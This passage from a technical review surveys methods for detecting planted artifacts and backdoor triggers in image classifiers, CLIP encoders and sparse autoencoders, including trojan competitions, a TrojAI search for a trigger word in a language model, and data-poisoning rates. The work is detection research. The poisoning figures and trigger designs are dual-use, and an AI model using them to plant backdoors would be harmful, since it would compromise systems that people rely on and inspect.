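Li and colleagues built ten more recognisers with two dependencies each. Five gave a full score only if both attributes were present, as with a wooden bench on a beach. The other five needed only one of the two, so a wooden bench anywhere or any bench on a beach got a full score. The table shows how many dependencies each agent identified.

| Recogniser requires | Agent | Neither found | One found | Both found |
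|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | New agent | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Both attributes | MAIA-style agent | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Either attribute | New agent | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Either attribute | MAIA-style agent | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Each group has five recognisers, so 20% is a single recogniser. The agent found neither attribute in three of the five "either" cases, so it can't be struggling mainly because it stops after finding one, as Li and colleagues suggest. For the bench recogniser it reported "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which fits many wooden benches but doesn't mention wood. Removing one sufficient attribute also leaves the score high if the other is present, so simple experiments can make it seem that neither matters.

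Classifiers trained on planted artifacts often resemble the "either" case. If half the photographs of a class carry a stamp, the classifier can learn to recognise the class from the object or from the stamp. Removing the stamp from a photograph of the object may then barely change the classifier's output, so the agent would have to add the stamp to photographs of other things to see its full effect.

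#### What an attached dependency cannot test

The dependency comes from a rule outside both networks, so no neuron or latent represents it, and the benchmark can't show whether neuron descriptions would reveal a learned dependency. Even the MILAN-style baseline describes the images with the highest final scores, so its poor result is weak evidence about MILAN's descriptions of neurons. The benchmark also doesn't show how results depend on how often an artifact appears in training, because the recognisers never trained on one.

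It also contains only attributes that are easy to put into words. SigLIP, the model that checks for most of them, needs the attribute as a phrase, such as "a red bus". An artifact like a faint grating, which a person might struggle to describe, would be a harder test of naming.

A similar agent could investigate the latents of an SAE one at a time, but this could be expensive. A full ten-round run cost Li and colleagues about $3, so running it on all 24,576 latents of the SAE that Stevens and colleagues trained would cost up to about $74,000. Most runs would end before ten rounds, and a good ranking of the latents would leave far fewer to investigate.

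Agents can also get the right answer without investigating. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may have memorised earlier analyses of the model it is studying, and that the reference explanations may be incomplete. An agent that examines a classifier trained on Waterbirds could name the background because published papers discuss it. A newly invented artifact avoids the memorisation problem because no published paper discusses it. The reference explanations for the 130 recognisers are also incomplete, because the recognisers' components have natural dependencies of their own.

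### When the images lack the artifact

A neuron description depends on the images used to produce it. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) introduced a method that assigns each neuron a phrase from a list, and the user supplies both the list and the images. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the result as a statistical estimate. Suppose a neuron $f$ and a concept $c$ are each either on or off for any image. One measure of their match is the probability that they agree, which researchers estimate from $n$ images:

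$$\mathbb{P}\big(f(x) = c(x)\big) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = c(x_i)\big]$$

If none of these images has a stamp, the estimate contains no information about how the neuron responds to stamps, and the neuron will get a name based on whatever else activates it.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much the choice of images affects neuron labels. They used Network Dissection, which compares the areas where a neuron is active with outlines of labelled objects. They labelled 123 neurons in a scene classifier twice, once with photographs from the ADE20K collection and once with photographs from Pascal. Sixty neurons received very different labels. One changed from "pool table" with ADE20K to "horse" with Pascal, and another changed from "washer" to "bicycle".

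Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether such neurons might respond to both things, but the score for the other collection's label was usually too low to count as a match. They recommend describing neurons with images similar to the model's training data. For a planted artifact, the obvious choice is the training data itself, because an ordinary test collection won't contain the stamp.

Even the training data may have too few stamped images if the describer searches only a sample of it. Suppose one training image in 2,000 carries the stamp, and the describer searches 10,000 training images for the 15 that most activate a neuron. The sample will contain about five stamped images. Even if the neuron responds most strongly to the stamp, at least ten of its top 15 images will probably be clean, and the description has to cover those too.

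The face experiment with MILAN shows how much choosing suitable images can depend on knowing what to look for. The researchers were looking for face neurons in networks trained on blurred faces, so they knew to inspect the neurons' responses to unblurred photographs. With only the blurred training images, they couldn't have seen that a neuron responded to clear faces.

The agent that Li and colleagues built can generate and edit images, so it isn't limited to a fixed collection. But its highest-scoring photographs come from ImageNet, which has no planted stamps, so it would have to think of adding a red square without having seen one. Too little variation in the images can also hide a feature that is present. The image generator almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. In a test with a tie recogniser that relied on the presence of a man, the agent needed more rounds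 when the generator drew mostly men.

Very small changes to the images can also alter a description. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, added random noise too faint to notice, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This substantially changed MILAN's descriptions of 29% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of one network, while Network Dissection's labels changed for 6%. MILAN may be more sensitive because it uses only the images that activate a neuron most, and slight noise can change which images those are.

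Srivastava and colleagues found that lower layers were more stable and that labels for colours and textures were harder to change deliberately than labels for objects. A description that mentions an artifact is therefore more credible if it stays the same with a fresh sample of images.

### When the images share something more obvious

Even if every top image has the stamp, the description may mention something else they have in common. MILAN uses information about where the neuron is active, which should direct it to a stamp in the corner, but it sometimes describes the surroundings instead. It described a neuron as "Athletes" when people had described it as responding to "the crowd". It also described a neuron for sea life as "Similar color patterns", and either kind of mistake could leave a stamp out of the description.

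Methods that convert each image to text before comparing them can also miss an artifact if the captions leave it out. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) presents one such method, Describe-and-Dissect. An image-captioning model writes a caption for each top image, and GPT-3.5 then summarises what the captions share, without access to the images. If the captions all read like "a small bird on a branch", GPT-3.5 can't identify a stamp, even if one is clearly visible in every image.

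Describe-and-Dissect partly compensates by also cropping the top images to the areas the network responds to most. A crop around the corner might show little except the stamp, so the caption would have to mention it. But Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) argue in *LINE* that crops often produce confusing fragments and overly broad descriptions, such as "various perched creatures".

Their evidence for this is mixed. They had an image generator draw each description and tested whether the neuron responded more to the generated images than to other images. Across four networks without a known software bug, Describe-and-Dissect had AUROC values of 0.77 to 0.85, and their own method had 0.93 to 0.97. But when they measured how well each description predicted the neuron's activations over a whole set of photographs, Describe-and-Dissect did better on both of the networks trained to recognise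 scenes. Neither measure would settle whether crops help with planted stamps, since the description "birds" can predict the activations of a neuron that responds to stamped birds. Experimenters would have to plant a stamp and compare descriptions made with and without crops.

Planting the same stamp on many classes would make it easier to name. Suppose ten equally common classes carry it, and the neuron responds only to the stamp. The chance that 15 randomly chosen stamped images all show the same class is $10^{-14}$, so they are very unlikely to share an object that could be named instead of the stamp. An artifact confined to one class is a harder test and better represents natural features such as a photographer's watermark on pictures of a single animal. For such an artifact, a describer needs images to contrast with the top ones, such as photographs of the same class that barely activate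 the neuron. These can be chosen without knowing about the stamp.

### When the vocabulary lacks the word

Methods that choose from a fixed list can't name an artifact that isn't on it. This failure tends to be hard to notice, because the methods still return the best match on the list, which may be wrong. If a list contains only objects, they will label a neuron that responds to a red square "stop sign", "envelope", or whatever else scores highest. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to a model of infant learning and found that some neurons received spurious labels.

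Zaigrajew and colleagues measured how often the best description found for a neuron came from outside a starting vocabulary. Their method scores the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes by how strongly photographs of each class activate the neuron, then keeps the five best and five random others. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposes a new phrase, an image generator makes five images of it, and the neuron's average activation on those images becomes the phrase's score. After a final attempt at a summary, the method selects the highest-scoring phrase. On average, 25% of the selected phrases weren't in the original vocabulary. For one neuron, the search started with labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and reached "weightlifting".

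The starting vocabulary still influenced which phrases the search could reach. The method failed to find a feature for graduation attire, which Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute partly to unrelated starting labels. The search improves on phrases that already activate the neuron somewhat. If a neuron responds only to a red square, all the starting objects might score low, and the scores would not guide the language model towards coloured shapes. The image generator must also be able to draw the artifact. It might produce a red square but is unlikely to produce a specific faint grating.

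Systems that generate free-form descriptions have practical limits too. MILAN can in principle produce any phrase, but it learned from people's descriptions of about 20,000 neurons. In tests on neurons it hadn't trained on, its descriptions used about 1,000 different words, while the human descriptions used about 4,600. It described a neuron that responded partly to musical instruments as "Noodle dishes". Current multimodal models have far larger vocabularies and recognise far more, so this kind of error should be less common with them, but they still need to be given images that contain the artifact.

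Users can add any phrases to CLIP-Dissect's list of candidate descriptions, including "timestamp", "coloured square", "black border" and "blur". Adding only the planted artifact would give the answer away. They could instead write a broad list of possible artifacts before anyone decides what to plant, and use the same list for the control encoder. The list would then not reveal which artifact was planted, but finding it would still depend on someone having thought of that kind of artifact in advance.

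## What image synthesis, clustering and error analysis recover

A neuron description can identify an artifact only if someone supplies images that contain it. Some other methods avoid this requirement or start from different evidence, and researchers have tested three of them on planted artifacts: synthesizing images that a classifier responds to, clustering the classifier's explanations, and analyzing its errors. None of these experiments ran an SAE on the same images, but their results show how well a search can do without one.

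### Pictures drawn from the classifier

Image synthesis starts from the network instead of a collection of photographs. A program repeatedly adjusts a picture to raise the classifier's score for a chosen class, and a person then inspects the result. If a classifier has learned to call anything with a fork a cicada, a picture made for "cicada" may look partly like a fork, even if the person has no photographs of forks.

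In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested such methods on a ResNet-50 classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They had planted 12 trojans, or backdoors, in the classifier. Each trojan's trigger is the planted artifact that leads the classifier to a wrong class. The network had learned to associate each trigger with its wrong class, unlike the rules attached to the 130 recognisers. The last column shows how often adding the trigger to a validation image produced the intended wrong class.

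| Type of trigger | Triggers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch placed on the image | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

The researchers drew the target classes at random, pairing the smiley emoji with "bullfrog" and elephant skin with "ice cream". Half of the patch and style triggers worked on images from only one class. The strawberry, for example, made the model label red wolves as geese but was meant to have no effect on other animals.

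Casper and colleagues compared nine synthesis methods, two of them new. Each method made 100 pictures per trojan and kept the ten that best met its objective. For every method, 100 people saw the ten pictures and chose the trigger from a list of eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time, averaged over the trojans. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together and did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. No method helped people recognise the styles.

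The study also tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch trigger. Most of them marked the patch little better, if at all, than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier. Synthesis therefore recovered more, even though it had no images of the trigger.

Images synthesised for individual neurons were less useful than images synthesised for the class score. For each trojan, the researchers synthesised an image for each of the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that most increased the target class's score when their activation was doubled. They suggest that these images were less useful because the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across several neurons, and because images for ten neurons include many features unrelated to the trigger. An SAE might help with the first problem by giving the trigger its own latent, but researchers would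 still have to find that latent among many unrelated ones.

### Why eight options make the task easier

Part of the 49% comes from guessing. If a share $k$ of the answers came from people who really recognised the trigger, and all the others were random guesses among the eight options, then

$$0.49 = k + \frac{1-k}{8}$$

which gives $k \approx 0.42$. Even this is generous, because people can use a vague picture to eliminate options. Someone who sees only that the trigger is yellow and round might rule out six of the eight and then have an even chance of being right. A person who had to name the trigger without a list might write "lemon" or "sun".

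People can also see from the list what kind of answer to look for. The methods were also given each trojan's target class and, if the trigger worked on only one class, that class too. In a blind search of the same classifier, someone would have to make pictures for all 1,000 classes and decide which pictures showed something that didn't belong. Most would show ordinary features of the class, and some might show natural spurious features.

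Casper and colleagues also caution that trojans tend to be especially strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than finding the faults of an ordinary model. But they add that a method could fail on 12 unusual triggers and still be valuable.

### Guessing the secret triggers

The same classifier contained four more trojans, whose triggers the researchers kept secret for a competition. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Competitors knew that the triggers were natural objects and could use any method to identify them, but they had no list of options, so the competition was a much better test of naming than the survey.

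The secret triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Five teams submitted 20 guesses, and 15 were right, counting "flowerpot" for the potted plant. Two teams identified all four triggers. The wrong guesses included a barrel for the trigger that led to "drum" and boxing gloves for the one that led to "punching bag". Photographs of punching bags probably often include boxing gloves, so the boxing gloves guess may describe a real dependency that nobody planted.

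Both teams with perfect scores compared the trojaned classifier with a clean one. One team used TextCAVs. A language model listed words related to the ImageNet classes, and the method used CLIP to convert each word into a direction in the classifier's internal space. It measured how much the target class's score changed along each direction, then ranked the words by how much more sensitive the trojaned classifier was than an ordinary ImageNet classifier. This is similar to the concept activation that Adebayo and colleagues tested, except that the user supplies a long list of words instead of a specific suspected feature. The search is still limited to the words on the list.

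The other team trained an image generator to produce patches that pushed the classifier towards the target class. The team also looked for classes that the trojaned classifier confused with the target but a clean classifier did not. The competition repeated the multiple-choice survey for the 12 known trojans, and this entry set a new record.

Comparison with a clean classifier removes much of the difficulty of synthesis, because both networks share the ordinary features of a class. A third team worked without a clean classifier and reported that strong natural features of the target class tended to obscure the trigger in its pictures. The team still identified three of the secret triggers.

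### Captions for synthesised triggers

One competition entry, FEUD, also produced a caption for each recovered trigger, so we can compare its captions with neuron descriptions. Its full results are in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting trojans. FEUD first synthesises a rough trigger, with a penalty for resembling the target class. A model based on CLIP then generates a caption, and an image generator uses the caption to redraw the trigger more clearly. The table shows shortened captions and the share of 100 survey participants who chose the right option.

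| Trigger | Caption | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Yellow object with a face | 82% |
| Clownfish | Clownfish in the water | 92% |
| Green star | Green star-shaped object | 45% |
| Strawberry | Fruit with a bite taken out | 17% |
| Jaguar style | Dog in the grass with a toy | 13% |
| Elephant-skin style | Plate of food with a banana | 5% |
| Jellybean style | Dog in a basket with a cake | 27% |
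| Wood-grain style | Birds on a tree branch | 5% |
| Fork | Fork on a plate | 85% |
| Apple | Someone holding a blue and green object | 3% |
| Sandwich | Hamburger with lettuce and tomato | 88% |
| Donut | Three donuts in a bag | 76% |

The average is 45%, the second highest in the competition. If we treat the captions as answers to an open question, four of the 12 name the trigger outright: the clownfish, the green star, the fork and the donut. A lenient judge might also accept the captions for the smiley emoji, the strawberry and the sandwich, for a total of seven. The sandwich's caption, "hamburger", is close but not exact, yet 88% of participants chose the right answer from the list, which shows how much the options help.

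The average for the four styles is 12.5%, the same as guessing. The caption for the jaguar style describes a dog, and that trigger's target class was the vizsla, a dog breed, so FEUD apparently recovered the class instead of the artifact, despite the penalty. Only 3% of people chose correctly for the apple, well below chance, so the pictures must have led them to a wrong option.

How strongly the classifier relied on a trigger doesn't explain how easily people recognised it. Elephant skin, a style trigger, changed the prediction every time, but almost nobody identified it. The fork changed it only 31% of the time, but 85% of participants chose correctly. FEUD was designed mainly for patches, and a style may also be hard to recognise from any picture because people tend to describe the objects in it.

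Other synthesis methods use a vision-language model to interpret the changes. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, use an image generator whose internal settings each control one feature, such as eyebrows or skin colour. They change one setting at a time, measure how much the classifier's score changes, and use the vision-language model to classify the feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task. The generator has to be trained on the same kind of images as the classifier. For a planted artifact, it probably has to be trained on the stamped images, since a generator trained without images of a red square in the corner is unlikely to have a setting for one.

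Reese and colleagues describe how TrojAI researchers also used SAEs to look for a trigger, but in a question-answering language model. The planted trigger was the word "playfully". The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on each of the model's 12 layers and compared the latents active on neutral words, such as "2024", in passages with and without the trigger. In several layers the two sets of latents overlapped less in the trojaned model than in a clean one, but the same was true of passages that had nothing to do with the trigger, so the result was inconclusive. A single trigger latent would barely change the overlap between two large sets, so this test could easily have missed one.

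### Outlying groups of explanations and neurons

Clustering relies on the assumption that a classifier processes images with an artifact differently from other images of the same class. Pahde and colleagues looked for such differences in the medical classifiers in which they had planted artifacts. They used a method that starts from the score for a class and works backwards, dividing the score among the neurons of each layer and finally among the pixels. The share that a neuron or pixel receives is called its relevance.

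Suppose a table has one row per image and one column per neuron, and each entry is the neuron's relevance for that image. The distance between two rows or two columns, $u$ and $v$, is

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Comparing rows shows which images the classifier handles in similar ways, and comparing columns shows which neurons it uses on similar images. A program then arranges the images or neurons on a flat map, with similar ones close together. People look for groups separate from the rest and work out what their members have in common. The analysis covers one class at a time because otherwise the groups would mostly correspond to the classes.

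For the skin-lesion classifier, Pahde and colleagues mapped the melanoma images in two ways, by comparing heatmaps of pixel relevance and by comparing the relevance of neurons. Images with the planted black circle formed a separate group in both maps. Images with rulers, a natural artifact in this collection, formed a group only when neuron relevance was compared. A ruler can lie anywhere in the photograph, so its heatmaps have little in common pixel by pixel, and a stamp in a random position would create the same difficulty. When the researchers mapped the neurons instead of the images, the outlying groups they point out responded to rulers, white hair and a bluish tint, but none responded to the planted circle.

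Electrocardiograms with the static formed a coherent group, but it didn't lie apart from the other recordings. Half of the recordings for that condition contained the static, so using it was normal for the classifier within that class. On the map of neurons, however, a separate group responded to the static. The opposite was true of brightened X-rays, which were easy to find by grouping the images but hard to see among the neurons.

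The timestamp on images of the digestive tract also didn't clearly stand out as an outlier, although only 10% of the diseased training images had it. For such cases, Pahde and colleagues recommend dividing the images of a class into a few typical groups and showing a representative example of each, instead of looking for outliers. An artifact can then appear as one of the classifier's usual strategies. One group of electrocardiograms consisted of recordings in which the classifier relied on the static.

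Pahde and colleagues conclude that they detected each artifact with at least one of the methods. But they knew what they had planted, and they don't report how often someone who didn't know would notice the right group. That person would have to examine several maps for each class without knowing which was the right one for finding the artifact. Many of the groups would also be harmless, because a classifier may recognise a rare kind of case in an unusual but medically valid way.

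A group can still be a good starting point for a more systematic search. The researchers computed a direction for the artifact from a few images with and without it, as in concept activation, and ranked all the other images along that direction. This ranking generally separated images with the artifact from those without it better than the best single neuron did. Some of the highest-ranked images contained natural artifacts that earlier annotators had missed. A person can check the top of the ranking, add new examples, and repeat the process.

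### Hypotheses from a model's mistakes

Error analysis examines where the model fails. If a classifier relies on a watermark, it should make more mistakes, or be less confident, on images where the watermark is associated with the wrong class. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses this pattern to find spurious features and then retrain the model without them, in a procedure called PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn).

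One of its tests is a version of Waterbirds with two planted artifacts. The background agrees with the type of bird in 95% of the training images, and a semi-transparent watermark reading "© PHOTOSTOCK" agrees with it in 90%. Alavi trained a ResNet-50 on these images five times and measured its accuracy when each artifact agreed or disagreed with the type of bird.

| Background | Watermark | Accuracy |
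|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 99.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 91.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 97.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 66.5% |

The watermark seems almost harmless when the background is right, but it causes a further 25-point drop when the background is wrong. Changing one artifact at a time can hide the model's reliance on it, as with the recognisers that needed only one of two attributes.

#### From mistakes to hypotheses

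For each type of bird, Alavi collected up to 200 held-out images that the model misclassified or classified least confidently, and compared them with 500 training images that it classified correctly and most confidently. On average, only about six of the difficult images in each class were misclassified, but the two sets still differed clearly. For landbirds, the watermark pointed to the wrong type in 26% of the difficult images and 2% of the confidently classified ones.

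A vision-language model captioned all the images, and the program used CLIP to find words that fitted one set better than the other. Language models turned the differences into hypotheses, such as "a seaside setting", and removed any that described the bird itself, leaving eight for each class. The program then matched each hypothesis to an available edit, such as swapping the background or switching the watermark on or off, and applied it. It accepted the hypothesis if the edit changed the model's score more than slight blurring or a small change in brightness did.

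This procedure identified both the background and the watermark in all five runs. In one run, it found the watermark only in a second round, after retraining had removed the model's reliance on the background. The final models, trained on images with random backgrounds and watermarks, were 98.0% accurate in the worst group. A version without class labels selected images on which the model was unsure or disagreed with a second model trained in the same way. It worked equally well in the three runs that tested it.

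However, the captioning prompt asked for "any visible text or watermark", and the available edits already included one for the watermark. Alavi acknowledges that this setup tests whether the procedure can choose among known edits, not whether it can discover new ones.

A version that made its edits with an image editor was less successful. In the run that Alavi describes in detail, it proposed no hypothesis about the watermark in its only round. It might not have been able to test one, because in a trial of three image editors, none added or removed the watermark in more than 9% of attempts. Over three runs, this version raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 78.9%.

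#### "Watermark" and "watermarks"

Before running the search, Alavi chose a list of keywords for each spurious feature. A hypothesis counted as correct if it contained one of them. Under the strict rule, a plural matched only if it was on the list, while the lenient rule removed a final "s" or "es" before comparing. The table shows precision, the share of accepted hypotheses that were correct, for the three datasets with exact edits. UrbanCars contains images of cars with two planted artifacts, the background and a second object such as a cow.

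| Dataset | Strict precision | Lenient precision |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Original Waterbirds | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| UrbanCars | 0.53 | 0.67 |

The list for the watermark included "watermark", "logo" and both "letter" and "letters", but not "watermarks" or "logos". The accepted hypotheses contained "watermarks" and "watermarks or logos", so under the strict rule the watermark counted as missed in every run that Alavi scored. The same problem affected the second object on UrbanCars, where the list contained "animal" but the hypotheses contained "animals".

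This decided the outcome of the study's main preregistered prediction, that the procedure would identify the true spurious features on at least four of five datasets with a precision of at least 0.5. In the run that covered all five, it succeeded on two under the strict rule and four under the lenient one. The prediction therefore failed under the strict rule, which was the primary one. Alavi had also preregistered the lenient rule before seeing any results, and it is clearly the better guide to whether the procedure found the watermark.

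The lenient rule still depends on word choice. It rejects "coastal", "seaside" and "forested" as descriptions of the background, though a person would accept them all. On CelebA, where the spurious feature is gender, it accepts "a beard" because that word is on the list. Precision scored with these lists therefore partly measures how well Alavi anticipated the language model's wording. A judge who compares meanings would not miss plurals, but would still need rules for answers like "a beard".

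#### What the edit test confirms

The test could confirm a hypothesis without confirming its exact wording. On the original Waterbirds, "vegetation", "waterfront scenes" and "a forested environment" were all tested with the same background swap, so they got the same result. That result showed that the model relied on the background, but not whether trees or water mattered more.

The test also filtered out very little. It accepted all 89 first-round hypotheses that had a suitable edit. Alavi then tried placebo edits, which replaced a background with another of the same type or moved a watermark without removing it. The test gave false alarms on 10 of the 30 placebos. The images came from the extremes of the model's confidence, so almost any large edit would move their scores back towards the middle. When Alavi required real edits to have a larger effect than placebos, the false alarms disappeared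 and the real findings remained. Alavi added this requirement after the main results, so it needs to be confirmed on new data.

Another experiment shows why the test should measure changes in the score. Alavi planted four artifacts in small pictures of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating. PEEL started from a list of candidate edits that included all four and found all four in five runs. With eight artifacts, a test that counted changed predictions found nothing in three of five runs, because the seven artifacts not being tested kept the prediction the same. A test that measured changes in the score found all eight.

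Error analysis also needs held-out images on which the artifact is misleading. In one of the other datasets, which shows dog breeds in different locations, the held-out images came from the same locations as the training images, and the model made at most five mistakes per class. None of the four surviving hypotheses matched the list of locations, although two concerned the background. If an artifact agrees with the class in every available image, relying on it causes no mistakes, so searching the mistakes can't reveal it.

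### What each search needs

Comparing these results with those for SAEs and neuron descriptions requires some care, because the searches start with different information.

| Search | Class labels | Classifier's output | Images with the artifact | Guess at the artifact's form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image synthesis | A target class, but no labelled images | Yes | No | Whether it is a patch or covers the whole image |
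| Clustering of explanations | Yes, to examine one class at a time | Yes | Yes | A fixed position, if comparing heatmaps |
| Clustering of neurons by relevance | Yes, to examine one class at a time | Yes | Yes | No |
| Error analysis | Useful but not essential | Yes | Yes, including some where it is misleading | An edit that can change it |
| SAE with free-form descriptions | No | No | Yes | No |

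Applying any of the first four searches to an image encoder requires choosing a set of classes or captions, and the search finds only artifacts that affect those. An SAE can work directly on the embeddings without a chosen task, but it then gives no indication of which latents matter for a prediction, so the right one is harder to find.

Of these searches, only image synthesis can reveal an artifact that nobody has a picture of. This helps someone who downloads a model without its training data. Someone who also has the training data could use any of the other searches, but would still have to look through many groups, hypotheses or latents.

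A fair comparison would plant one artifact and give every search method the same help. The two teams that identified all the secret triggers knew the target classes and had a clean classifier. An SAE search with the same help could rank its latents by their effect on the target class and discard those equally active in a control encoder. Until someone runs that experiment, the 15 correct guesses out of 20 are a useful benchmark for naming, but only for everyday objects and searchers who know which class to investigate.

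## How often the artifact must appear to be found

A search can recover an artifact only if the artifact appears often enough in the encoder's training data for the encoder to learn it, and often enough in the images searched for the method to detect it. If it meets only the first threshold, the encoder relies on the artifact but the search misses it. Planting experiments are meant to reveal this kind of failure, and measuring it requires estimating the two thresholds separately.

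### When the encoder learns the artifact

The first threshold depends on how experimenters test for reliance. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) used small pictures of dogs, ships and cars, and added a coloured square to the lower right corner of some dog pictures. They trained a small network from scratch at each of 17 within-class rates (the share of dog pictures with the square), from 0% to 100%. The three classes are the same size, so the square's overall frequency is a third of its within-class rate.

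They then tested the network on ships with the square and dogs without it. As the share of training dogs with the square rose, the network soon began to mistake the ships for dogs, but it still recognised dogs without the square until nearly every training dog had one. A test that only removes the artifact from its own class would therefore put the threshold far too high, because the square could change a prediction long before the network needed it to recognise a dog.

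Bacha and George also ran a search at each rate. For a given test image, their method finds the training images that most affect the network's answer, and then the pixels in those images that matter most. It does this by comparing gradients, the changes to the network's weights that would reduce its error on each image:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{test}}),\, \nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{train}})\big)$$

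Here $L$ is the loss on an image and $\theta$ is the weights. The method then measures how much $S$ changes with each pixel of the training image. For ships with the square, more of the most important pixels lay inside the square as the planting rate rose, so in this experiment the search improved as the network relied more on the square. The researchers had put the square on the ships themselves, so the search wasn't blind.

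Another of their tests came closer to one. They put a red square on training images of sheep but not on the test images, and the network often mistook sheep in the test images for cows. An ordinary heatmap of one such test image marked the sheep, since the image had no square. The new method found a training image of a sheep and highlighted its red square. They did not vary how often the square appeared in this test.

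CLIP can learn an artifact from a much smaller share of its data. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP models on 2.3 million captioned web images, some of which had a planted trigger and a caption about bananas. The success rate is the share of ImageNet photographs that CLIP classified as bananas once the trigger was added. The paper's "poisoning rates" are overall frequencies. The table shows results for two image encoders, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

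| Trigger | Captions | Overall frequency | Success, ResNet-50 | Success, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small black-and-white patch | Replaced | 0.01% | 100% | Not tested |
| Small black-and-white patch | Replaced | 0.1% | Not tested | 99.8% |
| Small black-and-white patch | Original, already mentioning bananas | 0.07% | 95.0% | 19.0% |
| Colour filter | Replaced | 0.1% | 78.7% | 41.4% |
| Regular ripple | Replaced | 0.1% | 67.3% | 82.9% |

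A frequency of 0.01% is only about 230 images. Huang and colleagues say that such attacks on classifiers trained on labels usually need 1% to 10% of the data.

The patch with original captions most resembles an ordinary spurious feature, because every caption is still correct. It took about 1,600 images, and the outcome depended heavily on the encoder. If a search failed to find this patch in the ViT-B/16 encoder, the reason might be that the encoder relies on it only weakly. Huang and colleagues don't say what share of the banana captions belong to these images, so the within-class rate is unknown.

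These frequencies are rough upper limits for the first threshold. For most triggers, the researchers tried a few frequencies and kept the lowest that gave a high success rate, so the results don't show how success rate changes with frequency. Success rate is also a demanding measure, because the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the photograph, so an encoder could rely on the patch at a lower frequency and still recognise most objects correctly.

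The study also provides weak evidence about the lower limit. Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of images that a detection method rated most suspicious and retrained the ResNet-50 version. The success rate for the patch with original captions fell from 95% to zero. Their detection results imply that the filter missed at least 5% of the stamped images, so at least 80 remained, or about 0.004% of the data. That was apparently too few, although the remaining images may have been those in which the patch was hardest for the encoder to detect.

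### When a sparse autoencoder has a use for a latent

An SAE has a limited number of latents, so an artifact gets one only if this reduces the training loss more than using the latent for something else. An idealised calculation gives a rough idea of how often the artifact must appear. Suppose every decoder direction has length 1, and the artifact adds a vector of length $s$ to a share $p$ of the embeddings. Suppose this vector is perpendicular to the directions of all the other active latents.

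Without a latent for the artifact, each stamped image adds $s^2$ to the squared error. With a dedicated latent at activation $z$, the stamped image adds

$$(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the sparsity penalty. This is smallest at $z = s - \lambda/2$, where it equals $\lambda s - \lambda^2/4$. The latent therefore saves $s^2 - \lambda s + \lambda^2/4 = (s - \lambda/2)^2$ per stamped image. Averaged over all images, the saving is

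$$p\left(s - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 \qquad \text{if } s > \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

If $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best activation is zero, and the latent saves nothing however common the artifact is.

When the dictionary is full, a latent for the artifact has to displace the least useful existing latent. Suppose $s = 0.6$, $\lambda = 0.2$, and the least useful latent represents a feature of length 0.3 that appears in 1% of images. That latent reduces the loss by $0.01 \times 0.2^2 = 0.0004$. A latent for the artifact would reduce it by $p \times 0.5^2 = 0.25p$, so the artifact must appear in more than 0.16% of images. An artifact planted in only one of 1,000 equally large classes can't reach this threshold, because it appears in at most 0.1% of images.

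The required frequency depends strongly on $s$. The table keeps the same penalty and the same competing feature.

| Length $s$ | Saving per stamped image | Overall frequency needed | Within-class rate needed in one of 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 4% | Impossible |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.44% | Impossible |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.16% | Impossible |
| 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.05% | 49% |

The two thresholds are linked if an encoder responds more strongly to an artifact that it saw more often in training, because planting more copies then increases both $p$ and $s$.

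A latent that merges the artifact with its class has a slightly lower frequency threshold. Suppose the class adds a perpendicular vector of length 1 and already has its own latent. A merged latent for stamped images of the class lowers the loss by $s^2 + \lambda\big(1 - \sqrt{1 + s^2}\big)$ per stamped image, or about 0.33 in the example. The artifact must still appear in 0.12% of all images, but with 1,000 equal-sized classes, an artifact confined to one class can appear in at most 0.1%.

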